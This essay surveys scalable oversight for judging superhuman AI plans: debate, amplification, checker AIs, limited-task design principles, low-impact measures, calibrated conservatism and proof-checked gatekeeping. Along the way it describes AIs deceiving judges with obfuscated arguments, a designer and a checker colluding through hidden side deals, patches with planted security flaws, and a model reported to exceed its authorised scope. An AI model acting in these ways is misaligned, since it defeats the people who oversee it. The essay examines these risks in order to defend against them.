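If a machine searches for plans that the operators will *find* legible, it is again optimizing for their approval, and it may choose a plan they only think they understand. The operators would need to test a plan's legibility by checking whether they can predict what it does in situations they choose themselves, and to treat a failed test as a reason to look into the machine's reasoning. As with plans, they also shouldn't keep asking for new explanations until one satisfies them, because this could select an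 explanation that is persuasive but wrong.

Christiano and colleagues worry that choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted results may be very effective. A company that insisted on understanding its factory could then lose to a competitor that didn't, even if both knew the risks.

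## Can other AI systems judge the plan for the operators?

Operators who can't understand the factory's design could ask a second AI to read all 10,000 parts and show them only the flaws it finds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this amplified oversight. Its ambitious aim is for people to judge an AI's output as well as they would if they understood all of the AI's reasons for it and had unlimited ability to think it over.

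DeepMind illustrates the idea with a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it. But if a second AI points to a few lines that seem wrong, a person can quickly judge whether those lines conflict with what the client wanted.

Even if operators learned every reason behind the AI's plan, they would learn only what the AI knows. They could still approve a compound that turns out to be destructive in a way the AI didn't foresee. DeepMind classes this kind of failure as a mistake rather than misalignment, and thinks it needs different safeguards.

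DeepMind also uses "know" broadly, to include information an AI has but can't put into words. A model might avoid a certain molecule because of a statistical pattern in millions of past experiments, and be unable to give a short reason. Methods in which AIs explain themselves or argue with each other may never reveal such knowledge.

### Dividing a question into easier ones

An operator who can't answer "Is the factory safe?" alone might be able to answer it by asking assistants what can leave the building, where it would go and whom it could harm, and then combining their answers. Christiano's iterated amplification uses this method to train AI. A person starts with an assistant that can answer only easy questions, divides a harder question among many copies of it, and combines their answers. Developers then train a new assistant to give the same combined answers by itself. With many copies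 of the new assistant, a person can answer still harder questions, so developers can repeat the process.

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, does something similar with ratings. Developers first train AI assistants on jobs that people can rate unaided. The assistants then help people rate a harder job, and developers use those ratings to train the next AI. One assistant might learn to trace where a gas goes and another to estimate what it does to people's lungs. With both, an operator might manage to rate a ventilation system that she couldn't rate alone.

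Somebody has to choose the easier questions, and badly chosen ones can miss the danger. For example, if operators ask about each part of the plan separately, they won't learn that two harmless parts are dangerous together. Small errors also accumulate over many answers, just as small risks accumulate over many approved steps.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) that two AIs should argue in front of a person. A debate runs roughly like this:

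1. Both debaters receive a question, and each commits to a different answer.
2. They take turns making short statements that support their own answer or attack something the other has said.
3. Each attack narrows the dispute to a smaller claim.
4. When the claim is simple enough, a person judges it and declares a winner.
5. Developers reward the winner and penalise the loser by the same amount, and the debaters learn from this over many debates.

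Researchers hope that lying becomes a losing strategy because the opponent can expose the lie. This works only if refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one, and they don't yet know when that is true.

A debate can greatly reduce how much the judge has to read. Suppose the case for the factory's safety rests on ten claims, each of these rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level then has a million claims. If a critic picks one claim to attack at each level, the judge sees about 60 claims and has to settle only the last one. A critic that knows where the mistake is can lead her to it.

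There is also a theoretical result about how far this can go. Take a statement of the form

∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ ∀*x*₄ … φ(*x*₁, …, *x*₁₀₀),

where each *x* can be true or false. In words, there is a value for *x*₁ such that, for every value of *x*₂, there is a value for *x*₃, and so on, that makes the formula φ true. The 100 values have about 10^30 possible combinations, far too many to check one by one.

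Two debaters can play a game over the statement. The one who thinks it is true chooses the odd-numbered values, and the other chooses the even-numbered ones. After 100 turns, the judge puts the values into φ and checks whether it comes out true, which takes very little time. The first debater wins if it does, and the second wins if it doesn't. If the whole statement is true, the first debater can win whatever the opponent does, and if it is false, the second can. So if both play perfectly, the winner is right about the whole statement, even though the judge checked only one of the 10^30 combinations.

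A polynomial-time judge does work that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Every question in PSPACE can be turned into a game of this sort without growing too much, so a polynomial-time judge can settle any of them by watching perfect debaters. PSPACE includes the question of who will win many kinds of board game. One of Wentworth's commenters compared answering that question to recognising the first half of a strategy for taking over the world.

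Perfect play is a very strong assumption, because it can require far more computing than anyone has. According to DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly removed this assumption in 2023 with a version of debate in which the honest debater can argue efficiently even if its dishonest opponent has unlimited computing power. The theorem also requires a judge who makes no mistake at the end and a question stated exactly, such as "Is φ true for these 100 values?" rather than "Is the factory safe?"

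Because a debate follows a single path, a dishonest debater can also sometimes avoid being caught in a contradiction. Suppose the designer says a valve is closed when the critic asks about escaping gas, but would have said it was open if the critic had asked about pressure. The judge hears only one of these answers. Barnes and Christiano therefore proposed cross-examination, in which the critic can erase the designer's memory of the debate and then ask it a question. Without that memory, the designer can't tell which answer would help, and it loses if it contradicts itself. In theory, cross-examination also lets the judge settle a larger class of questions, including some whose full proofs would be exponentially long.

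### A dispute about stage seven

At stage seven, the machine is making and assembling the factory's parts with the power off. Suppose the machine, as the designer, claims that "stage seven releases nothing that replicates". A second AI, the critic, replies that the waste contains molecular fragments that could copy themselves. The designer offers three claims in its defence, and the critic attacks each of them:

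| The designer's claim | The critic's attack | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Waste can leave only through the drain | Fragments also leave on the workers' overalls | Someone wipes the overalls and looks at the sample under a microscope |
| The drain's filter stops every fragment | The fragments are 50 nanometres wide and the filter's holes are 80 | An engineer measures the holes and the fragments |
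| Fragments can't copy themselves in river water | River water contains an ingredient that lets them | An experiment that nobody has done |

The dispute about the filter is a best case. The operator needs only two measurements to settle it, and an engineer can take them without trusting either AI. The operator doesn't need to know what the fragments are or why the designer made them.

The dispute about river water is much harder to settle. The designer calculates that a fragment would need a thousand years to copy itself, and the critic calculates three days. Each AI can divide its calculation into smaller steps, but the difference depends on how tightly two molecules bind at 10°C, which nobody has measured. If the operator picks a winner before someone measures it, she is only choosing the calculation that sounds better.

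She has still learned from the debate which experiment to do. She can have someone put fragments in a sealed tank of river water and count them a month later. If the critic is right, the fragments will have doubled ten times, to about a thousand times as many. If the designer is right, the number will hardly have changed.

The critic might instead say that only one fragment in a billion can copy itself. A tank with a million fragments would then have about a 0.1 percent chance of containing one, so a clean result would mean very little. The operator would do better to change the plan so that all of the waste goes through a furnace hot enough to destroy any fragment. She would then no longer need to know what the fragments would do in a river.

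She gets this far only because the critic knows that river water might be a problem. If neither AI has thought of it, the debate will end in agreement. Similarly, a debate about chlorofluorocarbons in 1930 could have exposed the danger to the ozone layer only if one of the debaters understood the chemistry. A critic that understood it could have suggested a laboratory test, such as shining ultraviolet light on the gas to see whether it gives off chlorine.

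### Mistakes that nobody can find

A critic can lead the judge to a mistake only if it knows where the mistake is. In a 1,000-line proof that 1 equals 2, for example, anyone can tell that at least one line is wrong, but finding it may take a long time. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit arguments like this, which they called obfuscated arguments.

Suppose the designer supports its claim about stage seven with 1,000 smaller claims. Exactly one is false, and neither AI knows which. The critic may have other evidence that the conclusion is wrong, but it has to guess which claim to attack, and it will be right one time in a thousand. If the judge sides with the designer whenever the attacked claim holds up, the designer wins 99.9 percent of the time. If she sides with the critic whenever it says there is a mistake somewhere, the designer will also lose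 when all 1,000 claims are true.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way for the critic to respond without finding the mistake. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat these steps with that claim, and continue until a person can judge what is left.

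In the example, the estimator can give each claim a probability of 99.9 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 claims are true is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37,

so the argument gives the conclusion little support. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, and it doesn't know which claim is false either.

A sound argument with 1,000 steps could receive the same estimates and fail in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that a true claim has a *stable* argument, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. They prove that, under this assumption, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent.

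Small changes in the probability assigned to each step greatly change the result of the long argument. If the right probability for each step is 99.99 percent rather than 99.9, the chance that every step is true rises from 37 to 90 percent. But suppose the designer argues that a fragment would have to get past three independent barriers, each of which stops it 99 percent of the time, so its chance of getting past all three is one in a million. If the estimator wrongly lowers each 99 percent to 98, that chance rises only to eight in a million, and the operator would probably make the same decision.

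Engineers like safety arguments of this kind, so it seems reasonable to ask the machine for a design that allows one. But a factory that is safe only if 10,000 unfamiliar parts all behave as predicted may not have a stable argument. The operator would also have to believe that the three barriers are independent. And if the debate ends on a claim about how two molecules bind, and nobody has measured that, she still can't judge the claim.

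### How well have judges done?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested a very simple debate. The judge was an AI that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one to support the correct digit and the other a wrong one. With their help, the judge was right 88.9 percent of the time.

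Most later experiments have used reading comprehension. The debaters can read a long text, while the judge sees only their arguments and short quotations that software has verified. Two early studies with human debaters found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy. A later study found that strong human debaters did improve it, but GPT-4 debaters didn't.

Khan and colleagues had more success in 2024. In their experiments, people who listened to two AI debaters chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who had neither help nor access to the text. But the people judging the debates lacked only information, and the honest debater could quote them the relevant passage, which they would understand immediately. The factory's operators have all of the design documents but can't understand them.

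Debate has done worse in experiments that come closer to this situation. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave a weaker AI judge the same information as the debaters, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge the question directly. Rein (2024) had AIs debate about computer code in front of people who had never programmed, and the results were mostly negative. DeepMind also cites an argument by Irving and Askell that debate helps only judges with a certain minimum ability, which the thirteenth-century readers of the air conditioner's design might well have lacked.

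More recent work gives some reason for hope on questions that ordinary people can follow. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people with different prior beliefs to judge claims about COVID-19. People were more accurate when two AIs argued opposite sides than when a single AI advised them. AI criticism can also help without a debate. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained an AI to point out bugs in AI-written code, and people who used it caught more bugs than people who worked alone.

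*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) asks what happens as the gap in ability grows. The researchers had AI models of different strengths play games in which one side oversees the other, and measured the models' general ability in Elo points, the scale that chess players use. In chess, a player who is 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one that the weaker player scores. The researchers then estimated how often oversight would work across a gap of 400 points if trusted models oversee somewhat stronger ones, which in turn become the trusted overseers of stronger ones still:

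| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game in which some players hide who they are | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

Success falls further when the gap is larger. These numbers come from curves the researchers fitted to the results of particular games, so they are at best a rough guide to anything else. But results differ widely between the games, and operators can infer little from a good result in debate about whether they would find a backdoor. Looking for one dangerous part in the factory seems more like the code game than like a debate.

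In 2023, Yudkowsky suggested a chess experiment in which a weak player faces a somewhat stronger opponent and takes advice from three experts, two of whom are lying. If the player does better with the advice than without it, that would be some evidence that people can benefit from AI advisers they can't trust. Members of the online forum LessWrong then tried this, calling it deception chess, but they played far too few games to measure how much the advice helps.

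The player can't follow the majority, because the liars can agree on the same bad move. She has to weigh the experts' reasons, but each expert can describe a long sequence of moves that she isn't good enough to evaluate. However, she knows all the rules, and bad advice often does visible damage within a few moves, which gives her a chance to work out who is lying. An operator, by contrast, may not find out that her adviser lied about the river water until the fragments are in the river.

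In all of these experiments, researchers have to know the right answer to score the judge, so they choose questions that somebody has already answered. The factory is new engineering, so nobody has a right answer to score the judge against.

The methods also have little practical record. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was "no documented case" of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols like these in production. A laboratory might use them without saying so, but people at these companies publicly describe something much simpler. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who says staff have "no choice but to ask another astra to read/use the outputs" of GPT-6 Astra. That description does not include a person who hears both sides of an argument.

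### When the checker sides with the designer

If the second Astra has the same hidden goal as the first, it may have no reason to report a problem. Yudkowsky thinks two AIs could cooperate against people even if they want completely different things. In *AGI Ruin*, he imagines a machine that designs nanotechnology and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and another that checks the design and secretly wants paperclips.

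The designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design, so it doesn't need to find out what the checker wants. The checker can rely on this offer if it can reason about the designer's code well enough to see that the commitment is real. People can't reason about the code that well, so they can't make a deal of their own. Yudkowsky also gives a version without this commitment, in which the designer hides a new superintelligence inside the nanotechnology. A superhuman checker can see that this superintelligence will divide the universe between the designer and the checker, but people can't understand the design.

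The offer could tempt the checker even if the deal will probably fail. Suppose the checker values half the universe a million times as much as its reward for an honest report. A 1 in 100,000 chance of getting it is then worth ten times the reward. This assumes the checker wants something that half a universe would give it more of. A checker that cares only about answering the present question correctly has nothing to gain from the deal.

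Eric Drexler, an engineer who helped found the field of molecular nanotechnology, replies that people can make collusion difficult. They can use many checkers, so that a single honest report is enough to expose the designer. They can train the checkers on different data and give them opposing aims. They can restrict which systems communicate, keep each one ignorant of the wider situation, and have it answer each question without memory of earlier ones. Drexler points out that developers would want to do most of these things anyway to get reliable answers.

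As with human inspectors, extra checkers help only if they are independent. Suppose each of ten checkers has an 80 percent chance of siding with the designer. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten side with the designer is about 11 percent. If they are copies of one model and all reason the same way, that chance is still 80 percent.

Yudkowsky finds it hard to believe that people could set up a situation in which 20 machines, all much smarter than the people, fail to notice that cooperating would serve them better. He accepts that if two AIs had exactly opposite goals, at least one might have a reason to expose the other. Debate tries to create this opposition by making one side's loss the other's gain. But developers control only the rewards in training, and Yudkowsky doubts that they can yet control goals with anything like the necessary precision.

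He would also rather not build machines that spy on each other, because such machines have to think about minds and deception. He thinks people would be safer with a machine that thinks only about nanotechnology, and an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds at all.

Drexler argues convincingly against the claim that superintelligent systems would *inevitably* collude. His argument also seems likely to hold for systems that can't yet verify each other's promises. It is weaker as a defence of two-player debate, because most of his safeguards require a larger and more varied group. One reader who found his case convincing still thought that two unconstrained debaters would almost certainly collude once they were capable enough.

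Operators would also find it hard to tell whether their checkers were colluding, because a dishonest checker and an honest one with nothing to report both approve the design. Operators could plant faults to see whether the checkers report them. But a checker could report every planted fault and still accept an offer to collude if the offer appears only in a real design.

### Questions with one-word answers

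Operators can also limit the answers a checker can give. DeepMind warns that people may always defer to an assistant that gives a persuasive explanation with its answer. One of Yudkowsky's design principles avoids this by using separate questioners that return only "yes" or "no", such as the one that checks a one-day task for effects over the next year. For the factory, another might check whether stage seven releases anything that can copy itself.

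A one-word answer leaves almost no room for persuasion. An AI that writes 1,000 words can choose from a vast number of messages, including the one most likely to persuade this particular operator, while a questioner can only answer "yes" or "no". A questioner also doesn't design anything, and its "yes" only raises an alarm. Yudkowsky would therefore allow questioners somewhat more intelligence than the component that makes the plan.

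But the answers come without reasons the operator can check, so she needs other evidence that they are good. Suppose she tests a questioner on 100 designs with a planted danger and 100 without one. It answers "yes" to 95 of the dangerous designs and 10 of the harmless ones. If one real design in ten is dangerous, and the questioner does equally well on real designs, a "no" lowers the chance of danger from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent, and a "yes" raises it to about 51 percent.

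That would be very useful, but it covers only dangers that somebody already knows about, as do the planted requests that test an operator's attention. Limiting the questioner's answers also doesn't prevent the deal that Yudkowsky describes, because the designer makes its offer inside the design and the checker can accept with one word.

The operator could follow up a "yes" with a debate to find out what the problem is, but she has to decide whether to believe a "no".

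### What would justify believing the judge?

She could ask a third AI to check the questioner and a fourth to check the third. If each check works 90 percent of the time and they all have to work, a chain of four checks works about 66 percent of the time. However many AIs she adds, the chain has to end either in something people can check for themselves, such as the size of the holes in a filter, or in an AI they trust.

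The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* why it is hard to justify accepting an AI's word. People want to know whether the AI would refuse an opportunity to cause a catastrophe, but they can't really test this without giving it one. So they have to judge from its behaviour in safe situations, and if they are wrong they may not get a second attempt.

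People may be able to trust an AI judge even if they can't safely test it in the situations that matter most. Carlsmith, for example, is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, although the friend has never had the chance. Researchers can also test an AI much more thoroughly than a person, by running it on an enormous range of inputs and changing one detail at a time. But even in safe tests, they may be unable to tell whether its answers are good, and it may behave well to win their trust. Carlsmith thinks it is a key open question whether scalable oversight can deal with the first problem. Scalable oversight uses AIs to help people evaluate answers, so people may need AI judges they can already trust to train new ones.

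Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers the more extreme case of people letting AIs do nearly all the work of making later AIs safe. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to use AIs that people can't fully trust, sets two main conditions: the AIs must not be scheming against people, and they must be competent and really try to do well on work that nobody can check properly. An AI could meet the first condition and still be a poor judge if, for example, it prefers tidy arguments or gives up too early when a question is vague.

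The AIs wouldn't need to be perfect at the start. Redwood Research hopes that good enough AIs will make their successors wiser and more trustworthy, and that this improvement will continue from one generation to the next. It calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". It puts the chance of success at over 90 percent, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over other dangers. That number is a guess, and Redwood admits that it isn't clear how the basin works or how hard it would be to get into. For most of the discussion, it also assumes that someone has dealt separately with scheming and with AIs that behave differently during tests, which are two of the main reasons operators would have to doubt a judge.

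Redwood Research recommends deferring first to AIs that are no more capable than top human experts, because such AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming. They might still work more than 30 times as fast as people. For the factory, such judges could inspect every part in a reasonable time, but they might not recognise many more flaws than a human expert would. A judge that understood the physics better than any person could recognise more flaws, but people would have less reason to trust it.

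Operators can start by deferring on only some tasks, and Redwood Research expects people to do this well before they defer on all of them. In the dispute over river water, the operator could ask an AI judge to predict how tightly several hundred pairs of molecules bind, then have a laboratory measure them. If the predictions were accurate, she would have good reason to accept the judge's estimate for another, similar pair. She would have much less reason to accept its claim that nothing else in the factory can copy itself, because no laboratory can supply several hundred correct answers to check such claims against.

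## Does confining the machine to one task remove the need to judge its plan?

Operators would have less to judge if the machine could do only a few kinds of things. A machine that works in one sealed building for a year, uses ordinary materials and knows nothing about people has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can go anywhere and study anything. Operators might then need to check only that the machine stays within its limits, and could leave the factory's design to it.

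### Rules for a machine built in haste

Yudkowsky set out his design principles for such a machine in 2022, in a work of fiction. The people in the story consider a limited superhuman machine too dangerous to build "just in case", but they work out in advance how they would build one if they had to hurry. Their principles are:

- Unpersonhood: the machine has no conscious experience, because it would be wrong to create a conscious being for this purpose.
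- Taskishness: its job, and every smaller job within it, has limits on space, time, knowledge and effort.
- Mild optimisation: it looks for an adequate solution and stops when it finds one.
- Bounded utilities and probabilities: it treats no outcome as vastly better or worse than ordinary ones, and ignores extremely unlikely possibilities.
- Low impact: its solution has few effects beyond those that almost any ordinary way of doing the job would have.
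- Myopia: each part of the machine works towards results in the near future.
- Separate questioners: the parts that ask safety questions play no role in producing solutions.
- Conservatism: it uses ordinary things where ordinary things will do.
- Conceptual legibility: it thinks in concepts that its operators could describe briefly.
- Operator-looping: people do the vital thinking that they can do themselves.
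- Whitelisting: its builders list what is allowed rather than what is forbidden.
- Shutdownability and abortability: people can switch off the machine, its devices and its plans.
- Behaviourism: it doesn't model other minds in detail.
- Design-space separation: no small change would turn it into a machine that works against everything people value.
- Domaining: it learns only what the task requires, and thinks about separate subjects separately.

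Mild optimisation matters because the highest-scoring plan may be unusual. Suppose 1,000 possible plans for the factory would meet the production target, and ten of them are harmful. If those ten have the highest yields because they cut corners, a machine that looks for the highest yield will choose one of them. A machine that checks the plans in random order and takes the first adequate one will choose a harmful plan only 1 percent of the time. This protection disappears if the machine has a hidden aim and first checks the plans that serve that aim.

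Bounded utilities, which score every outcome between 0 and 1, keep the machine from neglecting its job for the sake of remote possibilities. Without bounds, if it assigns a one in a billion chance to a disaster it rates a trillion times worse than failing at its job, the disaster counts a thousand times as much as the job. With bounds, the disaster hardly counts. Yudkowsky would also have the machine raise an alarm if something with a probability below about one in a million still seems worth planning for. Operators could act on that alarm without understanding the plan.

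Design-space separation is a reason not to give the machine a complete description of what people value, even if somebody could write one. With that description, the machine could identify the worst possible world as well as the best, and a single reversed sign in its goal could make it bring about the worst.

### What a lock or a meter can check

Operators can check some limits with a timer or an electricity meter. Other limits concern how the machine thinks, or everything its plan will do, and people can't read those off an instrument. Here is how six of the principles compare:

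| Principle | Can operators check it without understanding the plan? | What they can check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taskishness | Mostly | Time, electricity, money and floor space | Something small that keeps running after the deadline |
| Whitelisting | Mostly | Whether the machine used only the rooms, suppliers and computers on the list | A harmful use of something on the list |
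| Domaining | Partly | Which data and instruments the machine receives | What it works out from them |
| Conservatism | Partly | Whether each material comes from an ordinary catalogue | An unusual combination of ordinary materials |
| Mild optimisation | Hardly | How long the machine searched | Whether it really stopped at the first adequate plan |
| Low impact | Hardly | Effects that somebody thought to measure | All other effects |

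Whitelisting can protect people from dangers they don't know about. If engineers in 1930 had forbidden a factory to release poisonous or flammable gases, it could still have released chlorofluorocarbons. Allowing only water vapour, and using an instrument that detects anything else, would have stopped them 44 years before anyone knew that they damage the ozone layer.

A short list also rules out much useful work. The molecular factory can perhaps operate in a sealed building, but a pivotal act has to change the world outside, and nobody could write a short list of everything it may affect.

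Operators also need a way to make the machine keep to the list. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. So a leading developer apparently can't yet count on a model to respect limits that people can state. But OpenAI noticed the problem before release, which fits the idea that people can detect this kind of violation more easily than a flaw in a plan.

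The factory's operators should therefore rely on locked doors and disconnected cables more than on instructions. But people would have designed the locks, and a machine better at engineering than they are might get past them.

### How big is a side effect?

Low impact is the hardest of the six to check, but it would help the most if it worked. "Few side effects" ought to be a simpler idea than "no bad side effects", because nobody would have to list everything that people care about. Arbital's *Low impact* explains the hope that a machine that disturbs as little as possible will also spare the things people forgot to mention. For example, it would leave the ozone layer alone even if nobody had told it why the ozone layer matters.

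So far, though, nobody has found a definition that works. The simplest attempt is to count how many things an action affects. But every action affects everything at least slightly, since even the twitch of a thumb changes its gravitational pull on distant atoms. Every plan would then get the same maximum penalty, so the penalty would not affect which plan the machine chose. Worse, a machine with a crude picture of the world might see only a few effects of each action and behave well throughout its training, then stop behaving well once it had learned enough physics.

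A better attempt measures how far the machine moves the world from where it would otherwise have been:

penalty for a plan = E[distance between the world after the plan and the world if the machine had done nothing].

This has the same form as the condition for an abortable plan, and it runs into several problems:

- Weather is chaotic, so any plan will eventually move most of the air in the atmosphere from where it would have been. A hurricane that the machine causes on purpose might add nothing to the penalty.
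- If the factory's medicine saves lives, the death rate falls, and this counts as an impact. The machine could cancel it out by killing the same number of people.
- The machine could take control of the weather, or of its own programmers, to keep them as they would have been without it.
- If a second machine would have done the same job, each of the two can conclude that its own actions changed almost nothing.

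People want some of the effects of finishing the task. Patients should notice that they are better, and hospitals may earn less. But if the machine exempts everything that follows from finishing its task, it also exempts nanomachines that keep copying themselves afterwards. One option discussed on Arbital is to allow only the effects that most ways of doing the task would have. This would allow patients to be grateful but forbid the nanomachines from spreading. However, a machine that shuts down a nuclear power plant should release as little radiation as it can, even if most ways of shutting one down would release more.

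A pivotal act makes the problem worse because it is meant to change the whole future. A machine that tried to keep its effect on the future small would look for a version of the act that was likely to fail.

Arbital also suggests a more modest use of an impact measure. The machine could list the predicted effects of its plan in order of size and ask the operators about the largest ones, instead of minimising its impact. An operator doesn't need to know engineering to object to "the ozone layer will become 5 percent thinner". Unlike Karnofsky's tool and Bostrom's genie, the machine wouldn't have to know which effects she cares about. This seems a very good use for even a rough measure, as long as the list leaves out nothing large. But, like the genie's forecast, the list can include only what the machine foresees.

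### Teaching a machine to be modest

Builders may be able to train a machine to make low-impact plans without defining low impact, by showing it many plans and telling it which ones had too many side effects. Arbital calls this "much more nerve-racking" than having a definition that has survived years of criticism.

Somebody has to label the plans. Anyone can see that flooding the workshop is a large side effect of filling a cauldron, but to label a plan for the factory, people would need to know what the plan would do. They could train the machine only on small jobs and hope that it applies the same standard to large ones. Otherwise they would need AI help to label plans for large jobs correctly, which is the problem scalable oversight is meant to solve.

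Taskishness and whitelisting depend least on scalable oversight, because people can enforce much of both from outside. Low impact depends on this oversight both in training, when people label examples, and in use, when they check what a plan will do. Mild optimisation and domaining depend on oversight mainly in training. Builders could enforce them directly in a search program they had written themselves, but today's models learn how to search, so people would have to judge from examples whether a model had learned to stop early or to keep its subjects separate. The difficulty with conservatism comes mostly in use, when the machine combines ordinary materials in a way nobody has seen before.

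### Setting a limit on how often things go wrong

Operators who can't tell which actions are harmful might still be able to control how many are. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* presents a method for this, in which weaker AIs restrain a stronger one:

1. The stronger AI proposes several actions and gives each a score *U* for usefulness. One of the options is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.
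2. Each of the weaker AIs also scores every action, by whatever standard it likes. The penalty Δ adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for the fallback.
3. The system takes the action with the highest value of *U* − λΔ, where a larger λ makes it more cautious.
4. It then finds out whether the action did harm, and adjusts λ.

The adjustment produces the guarantee. If operators will accept harm from 5 percent of actions, then with the settings used in one of the experiments, λ rises by 0.285 after a harmful action and falls by 0.015 after a harmless one. One harmful action therefore raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. If harm happens more than once in 20 actions, the system grows more cautious until it takes only the fallback.

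More precisely, if α is the accepted rate, the share of harmful actions among the first *n* is at most

α + *C*/*n*,

where *C* is larger if the system has to become very cautious before it always takes the fallback. The weaker AIs don't have to understand the stronger one, or agree about what is good. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations that the system faces.

The proof assumes that the fallback never does harm and that the weaker AIs score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback. It also assumes that the system learns after each action whether that action did harm, although this feedback can have some random error or a limited delay.

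In one test, an AI wrote patches for 300 real software problems. For each problem it wrote a minimal, a moderate and a thorough patch, and half of the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model then looked for anything suspicious, each seeing the patch and four random files from the project.

| How the system chose | Patches with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
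|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| The method, with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| The method, with a 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but the added safety greatly reduced the system's performance. At the 5 percent target, the system solved only slightly more problems than if it had always taken the minimal patch. The loss was much smaller in a text-based adventure game with labelled ethical violations. There, a 15 percent target reduced violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent, and the system's reward was about the same as without oversight.

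In the software test, the researchers knew which patches contained a flaw, so they could tell the system after every choice whether it had done harm. The factory's operators often wouldn't know whether a choice had done harm. If the machine chose a gas that damages the ozone layer, they might record the choice as harmless for decades, and each such record would make the system a little less cautious. From stage nine on, the operators may not have a harmless fallback either, because doing nothing in the middle of a reaction could be the most dangerous option.

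The guarantee is also very weak for a short project. If *C* is 11, the bound for 300 actions is about 8.7 percent, but for the factory's twelve stages it is about 97 percent. The guarantee also limits only the *rate* of harm, so one catastrophe in 10,000 actions would easily satisfy it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* acknowledges that the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. The method could be useful for work made up of many small, reversible actions with visible results, such as routine programming.

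### Proof in place of understanding

For harms that must not happen even once, people would rather have a proof. A test of the factory covers only the conditions that somebody tried, but a mathematical proof can cover every input, setting and year of operation at once. David Dalrymple, a software engineer, built a proposal around this idea and called it the open agency architecture. It was partly an answer to Yudkowsky's claim that people can't check the plans that matter. Dalrymple agrees that a team of people probably couldn't check such a plan, and wants them to check something simpler:

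1. With help from AIs that are no smarter than people, experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world.
2. They write a specification, which states what the plan must achieve, what it must avoid and how likely a failure may be.
3. A much more powerful AI, on a sealed computer, looks for a plan and for a proof that the plan meets the specification in the model.
4. A small program checks the proof. This program acts as a gatekeeper, and a plan without a valid proof never leaves the computer.

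People have to understand the model, the specification and the small program, but they don't have to understand the plan or trust the AI that made it. Dalrymple expects this to be feasible because scientific principles and requirements are usually far simpler than engineering blueprints. If the AI finds no proof, the project fails without causing harm.

He would also replace the shutdown button with a timer. The task ends on a fixed date, and nothing that happens later counts towards the score. A machine that optimized only for this score would gain nothing by staying on after that date.

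The model can include things that nobody knows exactly. In the dispute over river water, the experts could have the model cover every copying time from three days to a thousand years, and a valid proof would have to hold for all of them. Nobody could then prove that releasing the fragments is safe, but they might still be able to prove that a hot enough furnace destroys them all.

The obvious objection is that a proof covers only what is in the model. Engineers in 1930 could have written down everything they knew about chlorofluorocarbons and flawlessly proved the gases harmless, because their model would have left out ozone chemistry. Dalrymple thinks that existing science is mostly good enough, and that a powerful AI is needed more for clever engineering than for new discoveries. That may be true of a water supply, but it is less convincing for a factory that relies on molecules nobody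 has made before.

A powerful AI would also make gaps in the model more dangerous, because it would search for any plan with a valid proof, including plans that have one only because the model is wrong. A machine that selects for approval exploits its reviewers' mistakes in the same way. Allowing for a wide range of uncertainty helps, but if the range is too wide, no useful plan will have a proof.

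The specification also has gaps. A proof can rule out a harm in every situation the model covers, but only if somebody has defined that harm mathematically. One critic asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not drive people mad with clever arguments. Another pointed out that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. A third doubted that any computer could check a model with so many possible states. Dalrymple conceded that existing methods probably won't scale well, and thought the search for proofs would need help from powerful AI. He once gave the whole approach about a 30 percent chance of working in time.

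The idea has had public funding since 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research for the British government. The programme, whose first director was Dalrymple, aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

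In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had intended to fund a team to develop special AI systems for the programme, but general models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from this work to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA said that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available.

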